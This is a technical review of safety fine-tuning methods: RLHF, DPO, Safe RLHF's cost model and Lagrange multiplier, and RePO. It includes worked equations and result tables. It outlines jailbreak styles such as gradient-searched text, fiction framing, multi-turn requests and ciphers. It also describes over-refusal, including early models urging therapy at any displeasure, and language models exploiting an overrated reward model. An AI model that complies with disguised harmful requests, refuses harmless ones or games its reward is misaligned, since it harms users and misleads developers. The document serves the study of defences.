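# Safe RLHF and low-rank safety fine-tuning: how they work, the annotated data they need, and how far their protection reaches

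## Refusal training, preference learning and the attacks they are meant to resist

Safety fine-tuning is further training, done before release, that teaches a language model to decline or safely handle harmful requests. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, learns a separate measure of harm from human comparisons and keeps it below a limit during training. Low-rank refusal training fits a small add-on to the weights, using pairs of harmful requests and refusals. Both adapt the ordinary methods for turning a text predictor into an assistant, and both depend on examples that people have chosen and labelled.

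### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models complete an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave the name, then continued with text about governors and executive orders and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

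Supervised fine-tuning is the first step of that further training. Developers keep the next-token objective but train the model only on prompts followed by good answers. The safety version of this data, called refusal data, pairs harmful requests with refusals or other safe answers.

Good answers take a lot of work to write, though, and for qualities such as tone or safety there is often no single correct one. In the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) say the main reason to collect comparisons as well is that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains on these comparisons. The standard recipe goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.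 They built it with about 40 contractors, using some 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for comparisons, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

The comparisons train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices. If answers A and B to the same prompt have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

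$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the probability that the annotator prefers A is 7.39/10.11, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. A reward therefore has no natural zero, and a high score does not by itself mean that an answer is acceptable. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The loss here is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if they picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more.

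In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step needs no annotation. The language model cannot learn from the reward model anything that the reward model failed to learn from its comparisons, and it may also find answers that the reward model overrates. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured this overrating at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained a language model against the first and checked its answers with the second. The two reward models agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores than the other.

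The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to an answer. If an answer has a reward of 2 and training has made it 20 times as likely, the logarithm is about 3, so $\beta = 0.1$ gives a penalty of 0.3 and leaves 1.7 of the reward. With $\beta = 1$ the penalty is about 3, which exceeds the reward. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations in 2026 use this penalty, though Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

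Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The objective has a known solution, in which each answer keeps its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant for the prompt. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus another constant, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because only differences count. The comparisons can then train the language model directly, with the loss

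$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In its basic form DPO learns only from answers already on file, many of them from other models. Lambert mentions a suspicion among researchers that it can push probability towards answers that appear in neither column of the data, and adds that nobody knows the practical effect well. For safety training that would be an awkward property.

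### When helpfulness and harmlessness disagree

Suppose a user asks for a cutting joke about a colleague's new haircut to read aloud at an office party. Answer A supplies a sharp one. Answer B declines to mock the colleague and offers a friendly toast instead. An annotator judging helpfulness picks A, and one judging harmlessness picks B. If a developer pools equal numbers of both judgements and fits a single Bradley-Terry model to them, the best fit gives both answers the same score and a 50% chance of being preferred, so the scores no longer show that A is more helpful or that B is less harmful.

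Bai and colleagues encountered this conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in two large sets of comparisons. For one set, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer; for the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one. A reward model trained on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Reward models trained on a mixture could handle both, and larger ones did so better, presumably because they could distinguish the two kinds of request. A single score can therefore manage the conflict, but the balance depends on the mixture. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness when judging the finished model. Safe RLHF instead uses a cost model to score harm separately.

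Too much weight on harmlessness leads to over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Early models in the Anthropic project recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought this happened because a flat refusal already scores near the top for harmlessness and only requires the model to recognise a sensitive topic, whereas a helpful answer takes skill. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* that refusal data produce over-refusal if they are too cautious and weaken the protection if they are too permissive. According to Lambert, over-refusal has become less prominent as companies have narrowed the range of harms they train against,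 and the accepted fix is still to change the training data.

### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is a request worded or structured so that a safety-trained model complies where it should refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalise this in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences. The attacker takes a harmful request $P$ that the model would refuse, applies a transformation $T$, and submits $T(P)$. The attack succeeds if the answer fulfils the intent of $P$. The judge, a person or more often another model, has to compare the answer with $P$, because $T$ may have hidden the intent.

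Some attacks use the model's internal signals or output probabilities to search for text that gets it to comply. Others spread the request over several turns of conversation, present it as fiction or argue for it persuasively, have a second language model rewrite it, or exploit a weak spot such as a language that is rare in the training data.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test that obtain a harmful answer. Published figures differ in what they count. Xu and colleagues count attempts:

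$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k$$

with $S_k = 1$ if attempt $k$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests and exactly one attempt per request works, the rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by requests. For a persistent attacker the second number is the relevant one.

A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0% attack success rate, so the figure means little without an over-refusal rate beside it. Yet 20 of the 28 earlier studies that Xu and colleagues compared judged attacks by success rate alone. Automated judges also make mistakes. In *AISafetyLab*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) reported a success rate of 40% or more for one fiction-based attack against some defences, but many of the answers judged harmful were stories or repetitions of the question that contained nothing usable.

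### Changing the weights or guarding a fixed model

Training-time defences change the model's weights. They include supervised fine-tuning on refusal data, RLHF, Safe RLHF and unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge or behaviour. Inference-time defences act while the model is in use, without changing its weights. They screen the request, add safety instructions to it, steer the model's internal activations or choice of tokens, or check the answer before the user sees it.

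Xu and colleagues observe that fine-tuning adds almost no overhead to each answer but needs good data, computing power and a separate run for every model. Filters transfer easily between models, but many add delay or extra model calls. Anyone running downloaded weights can also leave the filter out.

Zhang and colleagues compared both types on Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 chosen for its weak safety. They ran 13 attack methods on 50 harmful requests and measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The training-time defences were each trained on only about 1,000 examples.

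| Defence | Type | Average attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Fine-tuning on safety data | Training-time | 56.8% | 6.4% |
| Safe RLHF | Training-time | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Unlearning | Training-time | 14.8% | 20.0% |
| Classifier on requests | Inference-time | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Repeated checks on shortened requests | Inference-time | 23.1% | 99.6% |

Results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Under Safe RLHF, the success rate fell from 82% to 14% for an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for text, but only from 88% to 84% for one that mutates human-written templates. These results come from one weak model and small training sets, so they are a poor guide to how either method performs at full scale. But they show that the choice of attacks can determine whether a defence looks good. The classifier's perfect score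 also applies only to this set of attacks.

### Three kinds of robustness and the argument from coverage

Researchers use the word "robust" for at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others. The first is refusing harmful requests that are stated plainly. The second is refusing harmful requests that are disguised, which is what jailbreak tests measure. The third is staying safe after further training, whether that training is meant to remove the refusals or only to teach the model a new task.

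*GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) compares nine kinds of jailbreak with a baseline of plain requests. On the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, released in 2023, success rates ranged from 0% to 98.65%, depending on the jailbreak. Neither figure measures the effect of further training. Xu and colleagues also exclude attackers who can fine-tune the model, so a good result in their framework does not show that the model would resist such attackers.

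A common criticism of safety fine-tuning is that it protects only against what its annotated examples cover, namely harms the developers already knew about, in styles they had already seen. On this view, extending the protection means paying for more annotation. Mia and colleagues similarly write that RLHF and Safe RLHF need costly human annotation and "may fail on unseen jailbreak prompts", while fine-tuning on safety data depends on how diverse the data are. Xu and colleagues are more favourable, writing that a model fine-tuned on carefully curated data "can resist a wide range of attacks". Both remarks come from overviews of the literature, and neither paper offers an experiment that isolates the effect of coverage.

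The criticism's first premise is weak because models do learn more than their examples show. InstructGPT's training data were more than 96% English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that it sometimes followed instructions in other languages. The training method may also matter. Lambert describes a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate streets using compass directions and were then tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new format from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. If safety training generalized in the same way, Safe RLHF would reach further beyond its data than training on refusal pairs, but the experiment did not involve harmful requests.

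Generalisation can also work against the defender. A model that has learned to follow instructions in a rare language or a cipher, but has learned to refuse mainly in plain English, is vulnerable to harmful requests written in that language or cipher. Mia and colleagues cite studies in which encoded and non-English requests got past safety training in this way. Protection depends on how far refusal generalises compared with compliance, which can be tested directly by using attack styles that were not in the model's training data.

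## Safe RLHF: a separate cost for harm and a limit on it

A reward model fitted to pooled judgements can end up tracking neither helpfulness nor harm, as the joke about the haircut showed. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) ask annotators to judge the two separately. They fit a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harm judgements, then train the language model to maximise reward while keeping its average cost under a limit. The limit comes from constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent pursues a reward but may cause only a fixed amount of some kind of damage.

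### What the annotators supply

The model in training writes three to six answers to each prompt. Annotators first label each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if, read together with its prompt, it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which include violence, privacy violation and financial crime. The annotators then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the dataset that introduced this scheme, also required every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness.

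Annotators rank helpfulness without considering harm, so a thorough, accurate answer to a request for help making an illegal drug ranks high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. The safety labels add information that neither ranking contains. In the haircut example, annotators would rank the toast as less harmful than the joke, but they might well label both as safe.

A prompt with $k$ answers yields $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so three answers give three comparisons and six give 15. The reward model and the cost model are trained on the same pairs but on different judgments of them.

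### The reward loss and the cost loss

Both models start as LLaMA-7B, a base model that Meta released in 2023. The reward model learns through the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that annotators found more helpful and $y_l$ is the other one. The lack of a natural zero does not matter when the aim is simply to score high. A limit needs more, because "keep average harm below zero" is an empty instruction if adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

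The cost model therefore learns from the safety labels as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

In this loss, $y_w$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, so a higher cost means more harm. The sign $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one.

The first term is the Bradley-Terry comparison again. The two sign terms come from comparing each answer with an imagined answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The Bradley-Terry probability that an answer $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(C(y) - 0) = \sigma(C(y))$. If annotators labelled $y$ unsafe, training should make this probability large. If they labelled it safe, training should instead raise the probability that $y_0$ is more harmful,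 which is $\sigma(-C(y))$. $\sigma(s\,C(y))$ covers both cases. Each safety label thus acts as one more comparison, made against the imagined answer.

Suppose the cost model gives 1.5 to an unsafe answer and $-0.5$ to a safe one. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma(2) - \log\sigma(1.5) - \log\sigma(0.5) = 0.127 + 0.201 + 0.474 = 0.802$$

The safe answer adds the most to the loss, because a cost of $-0.5$ gives it only a 62% probability of being safe. Adding 10 to both costs leaves the comparison term at 0.127 but raises the safe answer's term to about 9.5 and the total to more than 9.6. The safety labels therefore fix the position of zero on the cost scale.

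Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, checked the position of zero cost on a later dataset by asking annotators to grade answers for safety. Zero fell where it should, between the highest unsafe grade and the lowest safe one.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, doubt that zero cost reliably separates safe answers from harmful ones. When two answers are both safe, the comparison term still raises the cost of the slightly worse one, and they argue that enough comparisons will push it above zero. Since $k$ answers give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, they argue that the comparisons outweigh the labels as $k$ grows, and they give a counterexample with five answers.

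The argument does not apply to Dai and colleagues' loss, which includes both labels for every pair, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. Suppose the worst of several safe answers has reached a cost of zero, above all the others. Each comparison pushes that cost up with a slope of less than ½, but the label in the same pair pushes it down with a slope of exactly ½, so the cost settles below zero. A real network cannot set each score independently, and it will still get some answers wrong.

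Pandit and colleagues ran the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF language model, and it marked only 94 as safe. Their own classifier marked 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of those. Pandit and colleagues attribute the cost model's low count to its sensitivity to keywords, because it gave an unsafe score to an answer that only told a novelist to call a locksmith. These results are hard to reconcile with the check in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, or with the original cost models' accuracy of 84% to 96% on test labels. The cost model may be less accurate on new prompts, or the two groups may have applied different thresholds to its scores.

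### From every answer to the average answer

The goal that Dai and colleagues begin with is strict:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and every answer } y$$

where $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to enforce this. It works from a sample of answers and improves averages, whereas the condition covers every answer that the model could possibly give. They therefore replace it with a condition on the average:

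$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[C(x,y)\right] \le \ell$$

The developer chooses the limit $\ell$, which the original paper writes as $-d$. An answer with a cost of zero has a 50% chance of being safer than the boundary, and one with a cost of $-3$ has a 95% chance, so a limit of $-3$ provides a safety margin. But the limit applies to the average cost, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones.

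The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[\, \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \ell\big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, and it is chosen to make the whole expression as small as possible. When the average cost is above the limit, the inner bracket is positive and raising $\lambda$ lowers the total without bound, so the language model cannot gain by breaking the limit. When the average cost is below the limit, the total is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the reward. The language model therefore does best by collecting as much reward as possible while staying within the limit.

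### How the multiplier moves

In practice the weights and the multiplier take turns, in small steps:

1. The language model writes two answers to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each finished answer.
3. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that caps the size of each change, adjusts the language model's weights.
4. The multiplier rises or falls according to a moving average of recent costs.

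The weight update in step 3 relies on advantages, which measure how far an answer's score exceeded what was expected. If $A_R$ is the advantage for reward and $A_C$ the one for cost, the model learns from

$$\frac{A_R - \lambda A_C}{1+\lambda}$$

Reward and cost count equally when $\lambda = 1$, and cost gets nine tenths of the weight when $\lambda = 9$. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps a large multiplier from inflating the updates. It would also weaken the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, so Dai and colleagues attach half of that penalty to the reward and half to the cost. The factor $1+\lambda$ then cancels, and the penalty has the same strength at any $\lambda$. They also mix in some supervised training on instruction data.

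The multiplier follows the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar{C}_k - \ell\big)$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is the moving average of the cost and $\alpha$ a step size. Take the settings from the final round of training, with a starting multiplier of 1, a step size of 0.04 and a limit of $-3$, and suppose the average cost is $-1$, then $-2$, then $-4.5$.

| Average cost | Distance from the limit | Change in $\ln\lambda$ | New multiplier |
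|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $+2$ | $0.04 \times 1 \times 2 = 0.080$ | 1.083 |
| $-2$ | $+1$ | $0.04 \times 1.083 \times 1 = 0.043$ | 1.131 |
| $-4.5$ | $-1.5$ | $0.04 \times 1.131 \times (-1.5) = -0.068$ | 1.057 |

At an average cost of $-1$, most answers already look safe, but the average is 2 above the limit of $-3$, so the multiplier that weights harm goes up. Once the average falls below $-3$, the multiplier comes down and the reward has more influence again. Because the rule updates the multiplier's logarithm, the multiplier always stays above zero, and harm always counts in training.

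*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) classifies Safe RLHF as a coupled method, which updates the multiplier after a limited number of training steps, before the language model has fully adapted to the old value. This takes much less compute than retraining the model to completion for every new multiplier. But Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that a partly adapted model gives an inaccurate estimate of whether to raise or lower the multiplier, so training can converge poorly.

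### Three rounds, from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

Dai and colleagues started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instruction following. They chose it partly because it gave safe and harmful answers in nearly equal numbers, which gave annotators plenty of contrast to judge. They ran the whole procedure three times, producing the models Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, they collected new answers from the latest model, fitted a new reward model and a new cost model, and used both to train the language model.

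Most prompts for the first round came from public safety datasets. By the end of that round the model handled most of these safely, so before each later round the researchers red-teamed the latest model, trying to get harmful answers from it. They added the attacks that worked to the pool of prompts. These attacks included role-play, requests to argue for something harmful, and harmful instructions hidden among other instructions. In some cases the model refused and then gave harmful information anyway.

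| Model | Limit on average cost | Starting multiplier | Step size | Safety labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 95.62% |
| Beaver-v2 | $-3$ | 0.5 | 0.04 | 84.54% |
| Beaver-v3 | $-3$ | 1 | 0.04 | 85.88% |

The cost model's accuracy on safety labels dropped by about ten percentage points once red-teaming began, likely because the remaining failures were subtler, such as refusals that leaked information. Its accuracy at identifying the more harmful of two answers stayed between 74% and 76% throughout.

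Crowdworkers labelled the finished models' answers to a separate set of evaluation prompts. They judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's.

Humans and GPT-4 also compared the models in pairs, and their judgments were converted into Elo ratings. In the human comparisons, Beaver-v3 gained 364 points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the standard Elo scale, those gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of direct comparisons. GPT-4's judgments gave gains of 245 for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness. According to Dai and colleagues, the model was already safe enough during the third round that training mostly held harmlessness steady and improved helpfulness, as a falling multiplier should allow.

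The researchers wrote some of the evaluation prompts for the 14 harm categories, took others from public datasets kept out of training, and added 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming round. The same team, attacking the same line of models, therefore produced both training and test prompts. The fall to 2.45% shows that the model learned to handle the kinds of request its developers had thought of, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can handle unseen attack styles.

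The experiment also can't show how much of the fall any safety training with two rounds of red-teaming would have achieved, because each round added new data as well as new training, and no ordinary RLHF model went through the same three rounds. The figure depends, too, on how randomly the model samples its answers. In *BeaverTails*, Ji and colleagues found that a Safe RLHF model still assisted with some harmful requests, and that this depended largely on the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness.

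### What the comparisons isolate

The Peking University group trained alternative versions from the same starting model to find out which parts of the method matter. The table shows the share of comparisons with Alpaca-7B that each version won, as judged by GPT-4 and reported in *BeaverTails*.

| Training method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Highest of 14 classifier probabilities as the cost | 74.00% | 64.50% |
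| Average of 14 classifier probabilities as the cost | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| RLHF on a single overall preference | 65.07% | 68.64% |

**A plain classifier as the cost.** Two of these versions kept the multiplier but replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. Averaging them did worst on harmlessness, perhaps because a clearly harmful answer and a mild one can have the same average. An answer that certainly belongs to one category and no other averages 1/14, or 0.07, and so does a mild answer with a 20% chance of belonging to each of five categories. Ji and colleagues similarly note that an answer with several flags is not necessarily worse than an answer with one. Dai and colleagues also tried using the raw output of a safety classifier as the cost, and this too improved harmlessness much less than their cost model did. They conclude that the cost model needs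 both comparisons, which give the language model a direction for improvement, and labels, which indicate whether it has met the limit.

Later evidence complicates that conclusion. Pandit and colleagues trained a single safe-or-unsafe classifier on 2,500 human-labelled examples, with no comparisons, and used its output as the cost. Over 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the resulting model to Safe RLHF 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. They also replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, so the classifier may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result shows that a classifier can serve as a cost signal, and the weak results from 2023 may be due more to the particular classifiers than to the lack of comparisons.

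**A fixed weight in place of the multiplier.** Dai and colleagues also kept both the reward model and the cost model but trained on $R - \nu C$ with a constant weight $\nu$. They tried 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still fell short of Safe RLHF, again with GPT-4 as the judge. They take this as evidence that the balance has to shift during training.

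In theory, if some model can satisfy the limit with room to spare, there is a constant weight on the harm cost for which training without a limit reaches the same optimum as training with one. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves this for the Safe RLHF problem, and Huang and colleagues use the result for a slightly more general version that includes the drift penalty.

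Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often. The harmful one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 2, and the safe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of $-2$. After training on $R - \nu C$ with a drift penalty of strength 1, the model gives the harmful answer with probability $\sigma(1 - 4\nu)$.

| Fixed weight $\nu$ | Probability of the harmful answer | Average cost |
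|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | $+0.92$ |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | $-0.92$ |
| 0.525 | 25.0% | $-1.00$ |
| 1 | 4.7% | $-1.81$ |

If the limit is $-1$, a weight of 0.525 meets it exactly. A weight of 0.5 narrowly violates it, and a weight of 1 gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. In this example, adjusting the multiplier during training is a way to search for 0.525. Testing seven widely spaced weights could easily miss such a value, and Dai and colleagues tried none between 2 and 5.

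Huang and colleagues tested the idea by calculating the right weight beforehand. They sampled 128 answers from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with the released Beaver reward and cost models, and computed the best weight for each of several safety targets. They then trained the language model once per target, using a DPO-style loss on preferences derived from the combined score. Safety improved by about as much as predicted. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, their models also offered a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than the other methods compared, including Beaver-v1. Part of that advantage may come from using DPO instead of PPO. Still, a well-chosen constant weight is evidently good enough, and the advantage of the moving multiplier is convenience, since the developer can set a limit without knowing the weight. Some tuning is still needed, as the limit, starting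 multiplier and step size all changed between the Beaver rounds.

### Does separating the two judgements help?

Dai and colleagues mainly argue that keeping helpfulness and harmlessness separate produces a better model. To test this directly, they took the answers from the first round, had annotators give one overall preference for each pair, and trained a model on these preferences with ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. In *BeaverTails*, the version trained on a single overall preference trailed Safe RLHF by 20 points on helpfulness and 14 on harmlessness.

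In these comparisons, the model trained on overall preferences lacks separate labels, a cost model, a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe, and a multiplier. Any of these differences could account for the gap. The fixed-weight experiment is cleaner because all its versions use separate judgements, and changing only the weight made a large difference.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* repeated the comparison on three generations of Llama, using a newer dataset in which annotators gave both kinds of judgement on the same answers. The figures are win rates against each starting model.

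| Starting model | Overall preference: helpfulness | Overall preference: harmlessness | Separate judgements: helpfulness | Separate judgements: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca on Llama 1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca on Llama 2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca on Llama 3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Separate judgements gave better results in every comparison, but usually by only three to six points, and on Llama 1 harmlessness hardly differed. With the new data, ordinary RLHF on a single preference did far better than in the 2023 test. Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement from separate judgements to both the separation and the Lagrangian method, but their experiment also can't show how much each contributed.

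The case for separating helpfulness from harm is stronger for the labels than for the training. Annotators agree somewhat more often when they judge one quality at a time, and separate labels let a developer change the balance later without paying for new ones. Training can merge the two signals without obvious loss, as Huang and colleagues did by combining both scores into one set of preferences. *BSO* (2026) describes a successor, SafeDPO, that keeps the safety labels but drops the cost model and the multiplier. It takes ordinary preference pairs with a safety label on each answer, swaps the two answers wherever annotators preferred an unsafe one to a safe one, and then trains as DPO does.

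### Stated limits and later use

Dai and colleagues list several limits of their work. The method covers only single-turn conversations, in which the model sees one request and gives one answer, so neither training nor testing included attacks spread over several turns. They had neither Meta's pretraining data nor a large, high-quality set of demonstrations, so they used the Alpaca data. They recommend adding checks before and after the model's answer, but their experiments did not include any. The work was expensive, which they say is typical of RLHF. They note that Llama 2 had already surpassed the base model they used.

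Safe RLHF also takes more compute than ordinary RLHF, because a cost model as big as the language model has to score every answer. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) says that Safe RLHF takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work tries to avoid its reinforcement learning stage. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) goes furthest, leaving the language model's weights frozen and applying the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes its answer.

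The Beaver results belong to 2023. They describe a 7-billion-parameter model with almost no safety training before the experiment, and a fall from 53% harmful answers to 2% is easier to achieve from such a start than from a current assistant that already refuses most plain requests. Researchers have since applied the method to newer models, though rarely to larger ones:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) follows the Safe RLHF set-up on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, with a stricter form of limit.
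- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images as well as text, and reports a better balance of helpfulness and safety than from training on a single objective.
- Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of objective on Pythia-70m, a model about a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B, mainly to check that their algorithm converges.

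The text models in this line of work range from 70 million to about 8 billion parameters, counting the Llama 3 version in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. Ji and colleagues explain that academic groups stay in that range because a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters fits on a single machine with eight data-centre GPUs, and reinforcement learning on anything larger takes substantial resources.

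## What a limit on average harm guarantees, and stricter limits

Suppose a language model writes 100 answers, and the cost model gives 99 of them a cost of $-1$ and the last one a cost of $+50$. The average is $(-99+50)/100 = -0.49$, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful. The same can happen under a lower limit. If the 99 safe answers each had a cost of $-4$, the average would be $-3.46$, which meets even the limit of $-3$ in the later Beaver rounds.

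A limit on the average restricts the total cost but not how it is spread across answers. If every safe answer has a cost of $-s$ and every harmful one a cost of $h$, a limit of zero allows up to $s/(s+h)$ of answers to be harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They give the example of one answer with a cost of $-10$ and another with a cost of 5, which average $-2.5$. With those two values, the limit would allow up to two thirds of all answers to be harmful.

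The cost scale makes this trade especially bad. An answer's chance of being more harmful than the boundary is 0.7% at a cost of $-5$ and almost zero at $-10$. Moving a refusal from $-5$ to $-10$ therefore adds very little safety, but it lets the cost of a harmful answer elsewhere rise by five without changing the average.

Trained models can also meet a limit on average harm while giving many harmful answers. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* reports a model with an average cost of $-0.58$ and a spread of 16.70 over 10,000 answers. If that spread is a standard deviation and the costs follow a bell curve, about 49% of the answers had costs above zero, meaning they were harmful. Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average made it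 no safer, because it already met the limit.

### Penalising each harmful answer

Rectified policy optimisation (RePO), the remedy that Peng and colleagues propose, ignores how far a safe answer lies below zero:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) - \lambda \max\{C(x,y),\,0\}\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

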